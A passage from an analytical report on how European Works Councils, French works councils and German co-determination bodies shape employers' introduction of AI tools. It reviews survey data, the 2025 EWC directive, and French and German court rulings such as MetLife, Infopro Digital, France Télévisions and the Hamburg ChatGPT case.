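Employers describe EWCs much more favourably. In late 2023, HR Policy Global, which represents the human-resources executives of large companies, published a survey with 96 respondents. Of the companies surveyed, 70% called their EWC constructive or very constructive, while 94% said it had become more effective over time and 2% said less effective. The group opposed the revision of the EWC rules and said the survey would help to "amplify the employer voice", so its members had a reason to answer favourably. The ETUI's respondents also had a reason to complain, because the unions behind the ETUI wanted stronger rules.

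Both sets of answers can be true. If an EWC asks sensible questions, gives its opinion on time and accepts the outcome without a fight, managers will call it constructive, and its members may say, just as accurately, that it never changed a decision. If the employers' 70% and the members' 23% applied to the same councils, at least 47% of those councils would be constructive according to managers but not effective at influencing decisions according to members. The two sides also agree that EWCs have improved. An EWC that goes from one stiff meeting a year to two useful ones has become more effective, even if the company has never changed a plan because of it.

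Survey results seem to depend at least as much on the question asked as on whether managers or employee representatives answer it. In another survey, for the European Commission, 70% of employee representatives called their EWC useful or very useful for involvement in decision-making. That is hard to reconcile with the 23% in the ETUI survey unless involvement means something less than influence. About 30% of managers said that involving the EWC in decisions was not useful, compared with 14% of representatives.

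### Can representatives judge their own influence?

Members can reliably report whether a meeting took place, whether they received documents beforehand and whether anyone replied to their opinion. They are less reliable about when management made its final decision, because managers may present a plan as a proposal weeks after settling on it.

Members are worst placed to judge their influence, because they would have to know what the company would have done without them. Managers may have dropped individual performance scores from a plan because they expected objections, in which case members will report no influence. If management had always intended to offer retraining but announces it after the meeting, members may take credit for it. The Finnish representatives also rated their influence as low, although the law seems to have saved jobs, which is a reason not to take such ratings too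 literally.

A better study would compare the plan a company first gave its EWC, the opinion the EWC gave, and the plan the company carried out. It would still miss concessions the company had already made in the first plan in anticipation of objections. But unlike the survey ratings, it would distinguish an EWC that obtained a ban on automatic dismissals from one that got only a friendly meeting.

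### Few lawsuits and small fines

An EWC whose rights are ignored can in principle go to court. The ETUI counted 160 national court cases about EWCs between 1995 and early 2023, or fewer than six a year across Europe. France had 50 of them, the most of any country, and French courts can suspend a company's plans until it has consulted properly.

BusinessEurope, the main European employers' organisation, argues that there are few cases because most EWCs work satisfactorily. The 2018 survey gives this some support. Only 15.7% of members reported a serious conflict with management over how the EWC functioned in the previous three years, and 16% of those conflicts reached a court. The most common reason for not suing was that the issue was not important enough (about 36%), but about 26% feared the consequences and 17% lacked the resources. Only one in five members said that consultation generally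 came before the final decision, so many must put up with late consultation without treating it as a serious conflict. We can't tell from these answers whether they are content or resigned.

Some EWCs have trouble getting to court. In Ireland, an EWC has no legal personality, so the chair of the EWC at the telecoms company Verizon had to bring a complaint himself, as A&L Goodbody's *Charpentier v Verizon Ireland Limited* explains. The dispute was about who should pay for a training course and an invoice. The Labour Court held that Verizon had already provided appropriate training. Litigating over its own expenses leaves an EWC with less time and money to contest the company's decisions.

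The penalties are usually too small to deter a multinational. They typically range from €5,000 to €10,000, and the maximum administrative fine in Germany is €15,000. Suppose an AI project would save a company €10 million a year, spread evenly. Skipping consultation to launch a month earlier would be worth more than €800,000, while the maximum German fine would equal about 13 hours of savings. Only about 11% of the EWC members who did not sue gave low sanctions as a reason, so larger fines would probably do more to change companies' behavior than to bring more EWCs to court.

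### What the 2025 directive changes

The European Parliament wanted much tougher rules, according to the European Commission's *Analytical Document* (2023). The final directive adopts some of the Parliament's proposals and weakens or omits others.

| Parliament's proposal | Final directive |
|---|---|
| Management must take the EWC's opinion into account | Management must give a reasoned written reply before it decides |
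| Courts can suspend a decision taken without proper consultation | No such requirement |
| Fines of up to €20 million or 4% of annual turnover | "Dissuasive" fines that reflect turnover or deter to a similar degree, with no amounts set |
| Companies with older agreements lose their exemption | Adopted |

For a company with a turnover of €5 billion, a fine of 4% would be €200 million. Under the final text, each member state sets its own amounts, so how well fines deter companies will depend on national parliaments. States must also give EWCs effective access to courts, and either make management pay the EWCs' reasonable legal costs or ensure in another way that they can afford to go to court. Managers who impose secrecy must give reasons.

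The new rules do not yet apply to ordinary consultations. The directive entered into force on 31 December 2025, and member states have until 1 January 2028 to pass the necessary laws, most of which they must apply from 2 January 2029. From 2 January 2028, however, existing EWCs can ask to renegotiate agreements that fall short of the new requirements. If the two sides have not agreed within two years, default rules apply, including at least two in-person meetings a year. Unions have started to prepare. *Stronger European Works Councils* (industriAll Europe, 2026) reports that more than 100 representatives and experts attended a conference on the new rules.

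The new directive's clearest improvement is to state unambiguously that the EWC must give its opinion before management decides, which the old one did not. Management must also reply in writing, which addresses the complaint that opinions go unanswered and forces someone in management to consider the EWC's arguments at least briefly. But the EWC must respond within a "reasonable time" that depends on how urgent the matter is, and management can decide on the same day it replies. A company that wants to deploy an AI system quickly will presumably treat the matter as urgent, leaving the EWC less time to respond.

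The directive does less to change management's attitude, which De Spiegelaere found to be the main influence. It does not require the decision-maker to attend, and no rule can make that person curious about what workers know. De Spiegelaere argued that EWC members have little leverage of their own, and recommended making their opinion compulsory before certain decisions and punishing violations more severely. The directive goes partway toward this, but it leaves EWCs optional, so workers in most qualifying companies will gain nothing unless they first ask for one.

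Researchers could test before 2029 whether written replies increase influence. In the survey for the European Commission, 46% of respondents said that their EWC agreement already required a reasoned response, and 33% said that it required management to take account of the EWC's opinion. Comparing councils with and without these clauses would be a useful test if researchers could allow for the fact that cooperative companies are more likely to have signed them. After 2029, researchers can also use the replies themselves, which should show what management accepted and what it refused.

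### Agreements and disputes about AI

Published EWC agreements on AI are rare. On 15 December 2025, the chemical company Solvay, which has about 9,000 employees, signed an addendum on AI to its 2020 global agreement on digitalisation, according to *Solvay's global digitalisation agreement incorporates issue of AI*. Its EWC and global employee forum also signed. Solvay went further than it had to, because the law obliges a company only to consult its EWC, not to reach an agreement with it. Solvay had also been negotiating about digital technology for at least five years, so it is the kind of willing employer with which De Spiegelaere would expect an EWC to do well. There is no public evidence that the addendum has led Solvay to drop, delay or redesign a system.

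Lawsuits are rarer still, and there appears to be no reported case of an EWC suing over the introduction of AI. This is weak evidence that companies are consulting properly, because EWCs seldom sue about anything, many AI purchases are too local for an EWC to hear about, and many of the large ones are recent.

The coming renegotiations could produce more agreements. The directive doesn't mention AI, but its default list of subjects for consultation includes new working methods and restructuring linked to the digital transition, which would cover a company-wide chatbot that replaces support staff. Only about 20 EWCs operate under the default rules, though negotiators elsewhere use them as a benchmark. An EWC that reopens its agreement in 2028 could ask for AI to be named as a subject, for notice before the company signs with a supplier, and for a technical expert at the company's expense.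 The directive requires the new agreements to deal with the use of experts, but an EWC would have to bargain for notice before signature. Of the three requests, that notice would probably give it the most say over which system the company buys.

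## France: consultation backed by court suspension

A European Works Council can seldom stop a company that ignores it. A French works council has no veto over AI, but if the employer introduces a system without consulting it, the council can ask a judge to suspend the system. Judges ordered suspensions in at least four AI cases between February 2025 and January 2026. The right to be consulted can therefore halt a deployment in France, but it is less clear whether it changes the deployment. The fullest account of what followed a suspension, from staff at the publisher Infopro Digital, describes very small changes.

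### How a consultation runs

Companies with at least 50 employees must consult the works council before deciding on matters that affect how the business is organised and run. The list of such matters, as translated in French Business Law's *Article L2312-8 of the French Labour Code*, includes "the introduction of new technologies" and "any major changes to health and safety conditions or working conditions". A council can rely on either ground, and the choice can affect whether it wins.

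The Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026) sets out the rules that Article L. 2312-38 adds for software used on staff and job applicants. The employer must consult the council before introducing any means of monitoring employees, but need only inform it about recruitment methods and automated personnel management. Under this article, a program that times support calls therefore requires consultation, while one that ranks job applicants does not. The council could still seek consultation on the ranking program by arguing that it is a new technology.

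The employer must give the council precise written information and enough time to examine it. The council may appoint an accredited expert to study the technology. According to DREETS PACA, the state labour administration in south-eastern France, the employer pays 80% of the expert's cost and the council 20%, and the expert must report at least 15 days before the consultation ends. The union FGTA-FO's *Veille juridique du 27 février au 12 mars 2026* (2026) warns that the employer can contest the appointment if the council does not state the legal ground for it.

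The council has one month to give its opinion, two if it appoints an expert and three in some cases, unless the council and the employer agree on another period. If it gives no opinion by then, its silence counts as a negative opinion, according to the regulation as published by French Business Law. A council therefore cannot block a project by refusing to answer. The employer must explain what it has done with the opinion but may go ahead even if it is negative, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins.

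This timetable gives French councils a weaker power to delay than Dutch councils have. A Dutch employer can avoid the wait by following the council's advice, but a French employer cannot, because the wait comes before the opinion. A French council can offer to give its opinion early in return for concessions, but an employer that is in no hurry can let the time run out.

If the employer starts a project without consulting, the council can go to a judge who handles urgent cases. When the breach of the law is obvious, the judge can order the employer to consult, suspend the project until the consultation is over and set a daily penalty for disobedience. These decisions are interim, so they settle less than a full trial would.

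### MetLife: a pilot that whole departments were using

In January 2024 an insurer presented its works council with a plan to introduce several AI applications. The council asked repeatedly for a consultation and eventually sued. The company opened one in September 2024, but it maintained that tests alone did not require consultation and continued to roll out the tools. In November the council returned to court and asked for more documents, more time and a suspension. Clawdey's *Metlife Europe Designated Activity Company*, which reproduces the heading of the court's order, identifies the company and lists five tools, including Finovox and the video generator Synthesia.

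The Nanterre court ruled on 14 February 2025. MetLife called the rollout a pilot, but it had given Finovox to everyone who reported to the chief operating officer and had trained the whole communications department to use Synthesia. The judge concluded that this was a first stage of implementation. He suspended the tools until the consultation ended and awarded the council €5,000 in damages. The council had asked for a penalty of €50,000 a day, but he set it at €1,000 a day for each violation.

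MetLife also argued that the council's two months had expired and that the council had given a negative opinion. The judge rejected this because the consultation was still open when the council went to court. This case took almost three months to decide, so if he had accepted the argument, employers could have defeated most such claims by waiting.

A Paris ruling from January 2024, described in Semaine sociale Lamy (2025), had already distinguished a test from a first stage of deployment. The case concerned a platform on which staff recorded the time they spent on each task, for comparison with a standard time. The trial was temporary, but the judge required consultation first because the company had decided to introduce a new system of this kind. On this reasoning, an employer may try out three products without consultation to see whether any is worth buying, but it must consult before it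 starts installing one it has chosen, even if it calls the first few months a trial.

### Infopro Digital: technology that is new to the company

Infopro Digital publishes trade magazines such as *L'Usine nouvelle* and *Le Moniteur* through two subsidiaries, Gisi and Groupe Moniteur. It gave staff generative AI tools that could polish articles, transcribe recordings, summarise texts and draft articles from the transcripts. The works councils of both subsidiaries spent months asking for a consultation. Management replied that generative AI was not a new technology and would not affect jobs or the organisation of work, according to the staff representatives' statement in *Le tribunal dit stop au déploiement de l'Intelligence artificielle générative*, published by the journalists' union SNJ.

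On 15 July 2025 the court in Créteil ruled for the councils. The judge held that nobody could seriously dispute that AI was a new technology, or that its use in the press was likely to affect working conditions. According to *L'IA suspendue*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, this was the first time a French judge had expressly applied the "new technologies" ground to AI. The judge suspended the tools until the consultation ended, with a penalty of €1,000 a day, but allowed the company's working groups on AI to continue. Each council received €5,000 in damages.

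The Paris Court of Appeal reached the same result on 21 May 2026 in a case about a specialist media company. The law firm Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026) describes the company without naming it, but it is very probably Infopro. The company had allowed staff to use ChatGPT and had put an in-house editorial assistant on its intranet, which matches the Infopro tools, and appeals from Créteil go to the Paris court. If the company is Infopro, the new suspension had little practical effect, because the councils had already given their opinions by December 2025.

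The appeal judges held that a technology is new if it is new to the company, however common it may be elsewhere. They also found it irrelevant that some employees had already used AI on their own initiative. Otherwise, an employer could wait for staff to start using chatbots informally and then claim that it was introducing nothing new.

### France Télévisions: one tool suspended, another allowed

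A judge reached different conclusions about two AI tools at the public broadcaster France Télévisions. The company had given about 800 employees access to MedIAGen, a secure platform for using generative AI products and building personal assistants with them. In February 2025, it told its central works council that everyone would get access. It was also replacing Raiponse, a chatbot that answers staff questions about human resources, with a new version based on a large language model.

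The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 02 septembre 2025* (2025) contains the judge's full reasoning. France Télévisions argued that MedIAGen merely made safe what employees were already doing, and that nobody had to use it. In response, the judge cited the company's own presentations, in which it promised greater operational efficiency and assistants that would automate everyday tasks. She also noted that until 2018 the law required consultation only on important technology projects likely to affect matters such as employment, pay or working conditions. Because the current text refers only to "the introduction of new technologies", she held that a possible effect on workers was enough to require consultation, whether or not the project was important.

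She ordered the broadcaster to begin a consultation within 15 days and to suspend the deployment of MedIAGen until the consultation ended, with penalties of €1,500 a day for up to six months. She explained that a suspension made sense because the final decision could still benefit from the representatives' opinion. She denied the council's claim for damages because the company's duty to consult had been open to serious dispute.

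The judge let the company keep Raiponse. The company had consulted the council about the first version in 2022, and she found that the second only added subjects and documents. The council feared that wrong answers might lead employees to give up their rights, but the judge replied that the first version had been right only about 85% of the time, so the risk was not new. This reply is the weakest part of the ruling, because a large language model may make different mistakes from the software it replaces, and more convincing ones. But the council had not identified any new function that would affect staff, so the judge had little reason to order a second consultation.

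### CS Group: similar software, new uses

At CS Group France, a software company with 2,241 employees, staff in two business units used a program called Whoz to record their skills and generate CVs. The licence was due to expire in November 2025, and management planned to replace Whoz with Napta and Cornerstone Skills. At a meeting on 17 September 2025, management informed the central works council of the plan but declined to consult it. The council sued, and the company halted the rollout until the court decided.

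The judge in Nanterre ruled for the council on 29 January 2026 because CS Group was going to use Whoz's replacements differently. The company argued that nothing was new, and she accepted that Whoz already used AI and that the replacements did not do substantially more. But the new software would cover all staff, and managers would use the data in annual appraisals, in assigning people to projects and in planning training. They had not used Whoz in individual reviews. The minutes of the September meeting also recorded that adoption would be "inevitable", which undermined the claim that employees were free to ignore the software.

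The judge ordered a consultation and a suspension, each backed by a penalty of €500 a day for up to 90 days, starting a month after the company received the order. Ignoring both would therefore have cost CS Group at most €90,000, or about €40 per employee. Larger companies might well be willing to pay that to keep an important system running, although openly defying a court has other consequences.

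### Copilot: a trial that needed no consultation

On 10 February 2026, a Paris judge ruled for an employer that was offering its staff Copilot 365, Microsoft's AI assistant, in a four-month trial for volunteers. The works council had appointed an expert, arguing that the trial was a major change to health and safety or working conditions. The judge annulled the appointment for two reasons, either of which would have been enough, according to CMS's *Copilot 365 n'est pas un projet important*.

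First, the trial was short and voluntary, and the company had not yet decided whether to deploy Copilot. Second, the council had not shown a real effect on health or working conditions. Copilot was not meant for particular jobs or tasks and did not change how the company organised work. The judge called the feared job losses and faster pace of work hypothetical, and said that higher productivity is not in itself a risk to employees' health.

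### What decides the cases

The number of people using a system does not explain the rulings, as this comparison shows.

| Court and date | System | Users | Consultation required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanterre, February 2025 | Five tools at MetLife | Whole departments | Yes |
| Créteil, July 2025 | Writing tools at Infopro | Offered to staff | Yes |
| Paris, September 2025 | MedIAGen | About 800, then everyone | Yes |
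| Paris, September 2025 | New version of Raiponse | 1,500 | No |
| Nanterre, January 2026 | Skills software at CS Group | Planned for all staff | Yes |
| Paris, February 2026 | Copilot 365 | Volunteers for four months | No |

What the employer has already decided matters more than whether it calls the project an experiment or makes use voluntary. MetLife and the company testing Copilot both described their projects as experiments, but only the company testing Copilot had a fixed end date and a decision still to make. Voluntary use helped the employer in the Copilot case but not France Télévisions, which had already committed to giving everyone access.

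A tool's expected effects on work can matter more than its technology in deciding whether an employer must consult. CMS's *Déploiement de l'IA* draws this conclusion from the CS Group case, in which software barely more advanced than its predecessor required consultation because of its role in appraisals. In that case and the MedIAGen case, the judge found evidence of these effects in what management had told its own staff. An employer that promises large efficiency gains in its presentations will struggle to convince a court that the same tool won't affect anyone's job. The risk is that legal departments will respond by making the presentations vaguer.

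The legal ground is the least settled point. The council in the Copilot case relied on the "major change" ground, so it had to show that the change was important. The France Télévisions judge had held that the "new technologies" ground does not require this. CMS argues that the Copilot council would have lost on either ground because it identified no foreseeable effect on staff. That is probably right for a four-month trial, but more doubtful for a permanent rollout to everyone, since MedIAGen was also a general-purpose tool and the judge admitted she did not know its precise effects.

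Councils also have to time their requests for an expert carefully. The Cour de cassation's *Arrêt du 8 juillet 2026* (2026), a decision by France's highest court for employment disputes, concerned layoffs, not AI. The video publisher Konbini planned to dismiss nine people, eight of them journalists, and its council wanted an expert to study the effect on those who stayed. The court upheld the refusal of that request because the company had not yet planned any new way of organising the newsroom. A council that requests an expert on AI on the same ground may lose that expert if it acts before the plan is detailed, but if it waits for the details, staff may already be using the system.

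### What happened after the suspensions

Infopro's staff representatives have published an account of what happened next. In late August 2025, six weeks after the Créteil ruling, management switched off ChatGPT and the in-house assistant, Digi. The representatives complained that the court had ordered it to switch off all its generative AI tools, not just these two. The consultation began in late September, and both councils appointed the same expert firm. The firm reported that staff lacked information and training and that management had no clear view of how AI would affect their jobs. Both councils then gave negative opinions.

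Management rejected the representatives' requests for a charter on AI use and for regular consultations as the project developed. It promised only a training plan, which the representatives thought might be far too small. It then restored access to both tools, which had been off for a little over three months, according to SNJ-CGT's *Déploiement des outils d'intelligence artificielle générative (IAg) à Infopro Digital* (2025). The representatives report no change to the tools themselves.

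In May 2026 Infopro announced that it would cut all 19 permanent copy-editing posts at the two subsidiaries. It planned to create five editing posts, whose holders would have to work with AI across 26 titles. Management cited falling print circulation and a "technological transformation", although a year earlier it had argued that generative AI was not a new technology. The representatives replied in SNJ-CGT's *Infopro Digital* (2026) that the two subsidiaries had earned an operating margin of 27% in 2024. They also wrote that the company had classed copy editing as an occupation at risk but had not put in place the retraining help it had announced.

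This account comes from one side, written during the dispute, but the main events are specific enough to be credible and fit how the law works. The court could make Infopro wait and consult the workers' representatives, after which the company was free to proceed. The consultation changed the timing of the deployment and perhaps the training, but not the choice of tools, and it did not secure the copy editors' jobs. The two expert reports may still have helped the representatives argue against the cuts.

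Infopro is also an unfavourable test of consultation. Its staff representatives complained of ten years of disregard for employees, and a company that consults only after being sued is unlikely to be swayed by the opinion it receives. Employers that consult on time do not appear in these rulings, so court cases probably understate what consultation can achieve with a willing employer.

There is less evidence of the effects of the France Télévisions ruling. In May 2026, the broadcaster's managers told the staff representatives' technology committee about AI tests in post-production, such as cleaning up sound, transcribing footage and colouring archive pictures. Technicians had often started the tests themselves. According to the committee's minutes, SUD FTV's *Commission Nouvelles technologies et Transformation* (2026), the production unit does not allow AI to generate images or voices that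 do not come from the original filming, and it prefers certified tools to open ones such as ChatGPT. Management saved a fuller report for a consultation of the central council later that month. The broadcaster was thus consulting its council about AI, but the minutes do not link this to the court case, mention MedIAGen or attribute the restrictions to the representatives.

A dispute at its regional network, France 3, suggests that an employer can meet its legal duty to reply without telling the works council what it will do. The council had given an opinion on Overdrive, a tool that automates work in the control room and that nobody in the dispute described as AI. Management replied mostly with statements of principle. All 24 voters then supported a resolution asking again for concrete measures, including enough staff for a safe rollout and regular drills for handling a crisis with a smaller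 team (CSE France 3, 2026).

The MetLife and CS Group rulings show only that consultation requirements can delay a tool. A judge who suspends a tool until consultation ends does not decide whether it is good or bad for staff, and the employer may relaunch it unchanged once the consultation is over.

### Is the delay worth it?

Employers object that consultation delays even modest projects. Mondaq's *Employers anticipate the need for prior consultation* warns of a one-month delay, or two months if an expert is involved, and says it is unclear after the MetLife ruling whether a very limited test requires consultation. Two months is a long delay for a product that its supplier updates every few weeks.

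The law professor Grégoire Loiseau argues in CMS's *Intelligence artificielle* that the France Télévisions judge ordered a consultation on a mere suspicion of risk, although 800 people had been using MedIAGen for months and any real effects should have been visible by then. In his view, a council must first point to a foreseeable effect, and cannot use the expert's later findings to justify having asked for an expert. He adds that suspending a system always has drawbacks, and is justified only if the employer can still change its plans in response to the council's opinion.

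The CS Group case is the best reply to the complaint about delay. If the company had opened a consultation on 17 September 2025, the process would have ended by mid-November, about ten days after the old licence expired, even with an expert involved. Because the company refused, the consultation had not started and the rollout was still on hold at the end of January. An employer can usually avoid such delays by consulting while it is still negotiating with the supplier. It can also cover several tools in one consultation, as MetLife did, though it must consult again if it takes further decisions in stages.

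Refusing to consult does not always delay the employer, however. France Télévisions had about 800 people using MedIAGen for more than a year before a judge intervened, and it paid no damages. MetLife's tools were in use for months, and its council was awarded only €5,000. An employer that thinks its council is unlikely to sue may therefore gain by launching before it consults. But a court suspension would then interrupt work that staff already do with the tool, which is usually more disruptive than launching two months later.

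Loiseau's objection is harder to answer. Requiring a council to prove an effect in advance would defeat much of the purpose of consulting it, since the employer holds most of the information. But if any possible effect is enough, a company with 60 employees might need a formal consultation before buying one transcription subscription. The Copilot ruling partly solves this by letting an employer test a small tool on volunteers for a fixed period and consult only if it decides to keep it. According to CMS, some recent company agreements also provide for informing the council before a test begins, which makes the council less likely to demand a full consultation during the test.

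## Germany: a veto over technology that can monitor workers

A German employer that wants to use software capable of monitoring staff needs the works council's agreement, or a ruling that takes its place, whereas a French employer can proceed once its council has had time to give an opinion. Most workplace AI records something about what its users do, so in law German works councils have a veto over most of it. They seem to use this power mainly to limit what managers may do with data about individuals. There is much less evidence that the veto saves jobs, and many councils say that management leaves them out altogether.

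### What counts as able to monitor

The veto comes from Section 87(1) no. 6 of the *Works Constitution Act*. The text refers to technical devices intended to monitor employees' behaviour or performance, but the Federal Labour Court, Germany's highest employment court, applies it to any device capable of doing so. In *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany*, Brenscheidt (2026) warns human-resources executives that the employer's intent is therefore irrelevant.

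The accounting firm PwC (2026) says the provision covers nearly all IT systems. For example, if Microsoft's Copilot writes the minutes of a meeting, the minutes show who said what, so other people can trace each participant's behaviour, according to CMS's *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI*. Even an employers' association, Südwesttextil, tells textile companies in *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025) that a theoretical possibility of monitoring is enough for the provision to apply.

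The veto also applies to software that was already in use when staff elected their first works council, according to Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026). For example, staff at a call centre that has scored its agents for two years could elect a council and demand negotiations over the scores. An employer that uses a system without the council's agreement risks an injunction against its use. A court may also find that employees did not have to follow instructions based on the system.

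Other sections of the Act give the council a veto over principles for assessing staff and guidelines for selecting them for jobs, transfers or dismissal. Software that filters employees for redundancy therefore needs the council's consent even if it monitors nobody. Covington thinks a general assistant such as Copilot would not usually fall under the rules on selection, though it may still count as technology that can monitor workers.

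### How a conciliation committee settles a deadlock

If the employer and the council cannot agree, either can take the dispute to a conciliation committee, whose decision binds both. Under Section 76 of the Act, each side appoints the same number of members, and together they choose an impartial chair. If they cannot agree on a chair, the labour court appoints one. The members vote first without the chair. If there is no majority, they discuss the dispute again and the chair joins the second vote, so the chair has the deciding vote when each side's members vote together.

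The committee must weigh the interests of the business against those of its employees, and either side can go to court if it thinks the committee has exceeded its discretion. The committee can also write terms that neither side proposed. For example, if a company wants to keep each agent's scores for a year and the council wants no individual scores, the committee might allow team averages, plus individual scores that only a trainer can see and that the company deletes after 30 days. In the Netherlands, by contrast, a judge decides whether the employer may go ahead without the council's consent.

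A German works council's veto therefore can't keep a system out indefinitely if the committee finds terms it considers fair. But the employer may not get the system it asked for, and it has to wait for the committee to decide.

### Where the council can only advise

The council has weaker rights over several decisions that may matter more to workers than monitoring does.

| Employer's decision | Works council's right |
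|---|---|
| Plans to use AI | Information and consultation |
| Introduces software that can monitor staff | Veto |
| Sets rules for assessing or selecting staff with AI | Veto |
| Cuts jobs as part of a major change | Information, consultation and negotiation, but no veto |
| Compensates staff for the effects of that change | Can force a settlement |

Section 90 requires the employer to tell the council about planned working methods, including any use of AI, and to discuss the effects on staff while the council's suggestions can still influence the plan. The council can go to court to obtain this discussion, but the employer makes the decision. Early consultation is important because councils can often use their veto only late in the process. According to Haipeter, Wannöffel and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centered AI through employee participation*, councils can often find out only after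 the purchase whether a system can collect personal data. By then the company has chosen its product, and the council is left to bargain over settings and terms of use.

A 2021 reform, the Works Council Modernisation Act, made it easier for councils to get technical advice. A council normally has to show that it needs an outside expert before the employer must pay for one. When the council has to assess AI, the law presumes this need, as the law firm Freshfields explains. The council and the employer must still agree on the expert and the fee.

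Job cuts fall under Sections 111 and 112. The employer must try to negotiate an agreement on whether, when and how to carry out the change, but the council cannot force it to sign one. The council can force the employer to accept a social plan, which reduces or compensates for the harm to staff, for example through severance pay. So a company may need its council's consent for software that counts the calls each agent answers, but not for the decision to replace half of those agents with a chatbot.

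### ChatGPT through private accounts

The first German ruling on ChatGPT at work went against the works council. A global medical technology maker allowed its staff to use ChatGPT and similar tools, and published guidelines for using them on its intranet. Littler, the law firm that won the case, says the company did not provide accounts, so employees who wanted to use ChatGPT had to open private ones at their own expense and work through a web browser. The group works council, which represents staff across several companies under the same ownership, asked the Hamburg Labour Court to ban the tools and have the guidelines taken down (Fingerle and Schubert, 2024).

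The court refused on 16 January 2024. It held that the guidelines dealt with how employees do their work, which an employer can decide alone, according to the human-resources association SHRM. The monitoring veto did not apply because the company had not installed ChatGPT on its devices and employees used their own accounts, according to the law firm Orrick's *AI and German Co-Determination* (2024). Browsers can record what staff do, but the group already had an agreement with the council on browser use.

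The company also required staff to label work they had produced with AI, which could show managers who was using it. According to SKW Schwarz, the court did not count this as technical monitoring because employees added the labels themselves. The health and safety veto did not apply either, according to Employment Law Worldview.

This exception is narrow, because the veto would very probably have applied if the company had bought the accounts and could see how people used them. The ruling also gives employers an odd incentive to leave staff using private accounts, over which they have the least control, to avoid negotiating. A veto limited to monitoring can therefore miss a use of AI that a general consultation right would cover, as the French right did in the Paris appeal over ChatGPT.

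No higher court appears to have ruled on AI under the monitoring provision since then, and Südwesttextil was still citing the Hamburg decision in November 2025. However, the Federal Labour Court ruled on 28 January 2026 that workers in a business run through an app can elect a works council for their own area only if that area counts as an establishment or an independent part of one (Benecke, 2026). Regional courts in Cologne, Schleswig-Holstein and Hamburg had held that this requires human managers on site and that instructions from an app are not enough, according to Simmons & Simmons' *No works council election for app/AI organisations*.

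Delivery riders who get their shifts and orders from an app may therefore be unable to elect a local council, although few workers have more reason to want a say over monitoring. They might be able to vote for a council that covers more of the company, but its members could work hundreds of kilometres away.

### How many councils take part

A veto is of little use to a council that management does not involve. *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) has the best figures, from the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin's surveys of 385 German companies in 2024 and 440 in 2025. The companies had at least 50 employees and came from manufacturing, energy and service industries with high potential for AI. Interviewers spoke to a manager at every company and to a works council member at 224 of them in 2024 and 233 in 2025.

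In 2025, 53% of the councils took part in introducing new technology, 44% in monitoring its use and 35% in planning it. The questions covered new technology in general, not just AI, and the answers had not changed significantly since 2024. Given how broadly the courts interpret the monitoring provision, 53% is low. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack describe "two distinct worlds of co-determination". In about half of the companies, management cooperates with the council, while in the other half the council has to fight repeatedly even for rights the law guarantees.

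Companies involve councils more in introducing technology than in planning it, but the veto may not be the reason. Councils have a veto over introduction and only a consultation right over planning, yet they reported almost the same pattern for ordinary employees, who have no veto over either. Companies involved employees in introducing technology in 49% of cases and in planning it in 32%. Managers seem to find it easier to involve anyone once they have chosen a product.

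Councils are nevertheless becoming better prepared for AI.

| Works councils' answers | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Management gives us enough information to understand the AI in use | 25% | 37% |
| We have enough opportunities for training | 42% | 57% |
| We have taken no steps to build expertise in AI | 70% | 51% |
| We have used the 2021 right to an outside expert | 16% | 17% |
| We disagree with management about what counts as AI | 22% | 28% |
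| We have an agreement specifically on AI | 4 companies | 31 companies |

Among the 160 companies that took part in both years, the number with an AI agreement rose from 2 to 12, so a change in the sample does not fully explain the increase. Still, the 31 companies with an AI agreement in 2025 were only about 13% of those where interviewers spoke to the council that year. Others regulate AI through their general IT agreements.

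The right to an expert has made less difference than expected. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack suggest that it may even cause some of the disputes over what counts as AI, because a council can claim an expert at the company's expense only if the software qualifies. Haipeter and colleagues mention employers who wanted to count only self-learning systems as AI. The monitoring veto avoids this problem because it depends on what software can record, not on how it works.

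These surveys can't show what effect works councils have, because every company in them had one. The share of companies using AI in regular operations rose from 50% to 62% in a year, so the veto did not prevent widespread adoption, but it may have slowed it.

### What the agreements change

Deutsche Telekom has one of the most detailed sets of AI rules in Germany, covering more than 90,000 workers there. Its management and group works council signed an "AI Manifesto" in October 2022. Haipeter and colleagues studied the manifesto using company agreements and interviews with council members.

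| Subject | Rule at Deutsche Telekom |
|---|---|
| Performance data | AI must not control employees' performance or behaviour |
| Permitted purposes | No analysis of emotions or mental state, and no use of biometric data unless another agreement allows it |
| Decisions about staff | Only a person may draw conclusions that have legal or similarly serious effects on an employee |
| Review | Employees can ask for a review of a machine's conclusion that affects them, and the council can demand extra checks of a system |
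| Openness | Employees must know when they are dealing with a learning machine |
| Training | Responsible managers and the council's IT specialists receive continuous training |
| Efficiency plans | Management must tell the council its digitalisation goals in advance |

In a call centre, these rules would let software suggest answers to an agent but would stop a manager from disciplining the agent over an automated score. They would also prevent the company from using the agent's voice to judge how stressed or cheerful the agent is. The rules substantially change how the company may use the software, but they do not give agents a share of the time saved, and Haipeter and colleagues' account of them includes no job guarantee.

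The council sorts each planned system into one of five levels of risk. A level 1 system has little or no potential to harm employees and needs no separate agreement. At level 2, where software reduces employees' freedom to make decisions, management must be open about how it works and assess the risks. Systems at levels 3 and 4, which include sensors that record behaviour, need approval in advance or face a ban. At level 5 the council rejects the system, for example because it could monitor performance in ways that affect pay. But the council may still partly agree if the company can show that it has ruled out the offending functions, so the veto can lead to a modified product instead of none.

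Council members said they had rarely needed to use the veto, and that when they did, the cause was often a misunderstanding. Managers may avoid proposing things the council would reject, or they may never have wanted those things, and it is impossible to tell which from the case study.

IBM's German operation signed an agreement on AI in 2020, building on an earlier agreement on IT systems that excluded the monitoring of performance and behaviour. Managers, council members, IT specialists and representatives of severely disabled employees attended workshops together to learn how the technology works and collect topics for the agreement. They concentrated on keeping people in charge of decisions, allowing them to intervene, and preventing discrimination. IBM also uses risk categories, fact sheets on AI systems, and an ethics council that examines new applications.

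Siemens had made less progress by 2023. The company had to describe the functions and likely effects of each AI application on an "AI card", and its council had obtained guidelines on data protection and storage. But Siemens had no general agreement on AI, and the council usually reacted after a system had arrived. The same veto thus produced different results at IBM and Siemens, which suggests that the legal right matters less than what the council and management do with it. *Building Worker Voice and Power in AI Decisions* (2026), a comparison of three German technology companies in *Work and Occupations*, also examines the conditions in which councils gain influence over AI.

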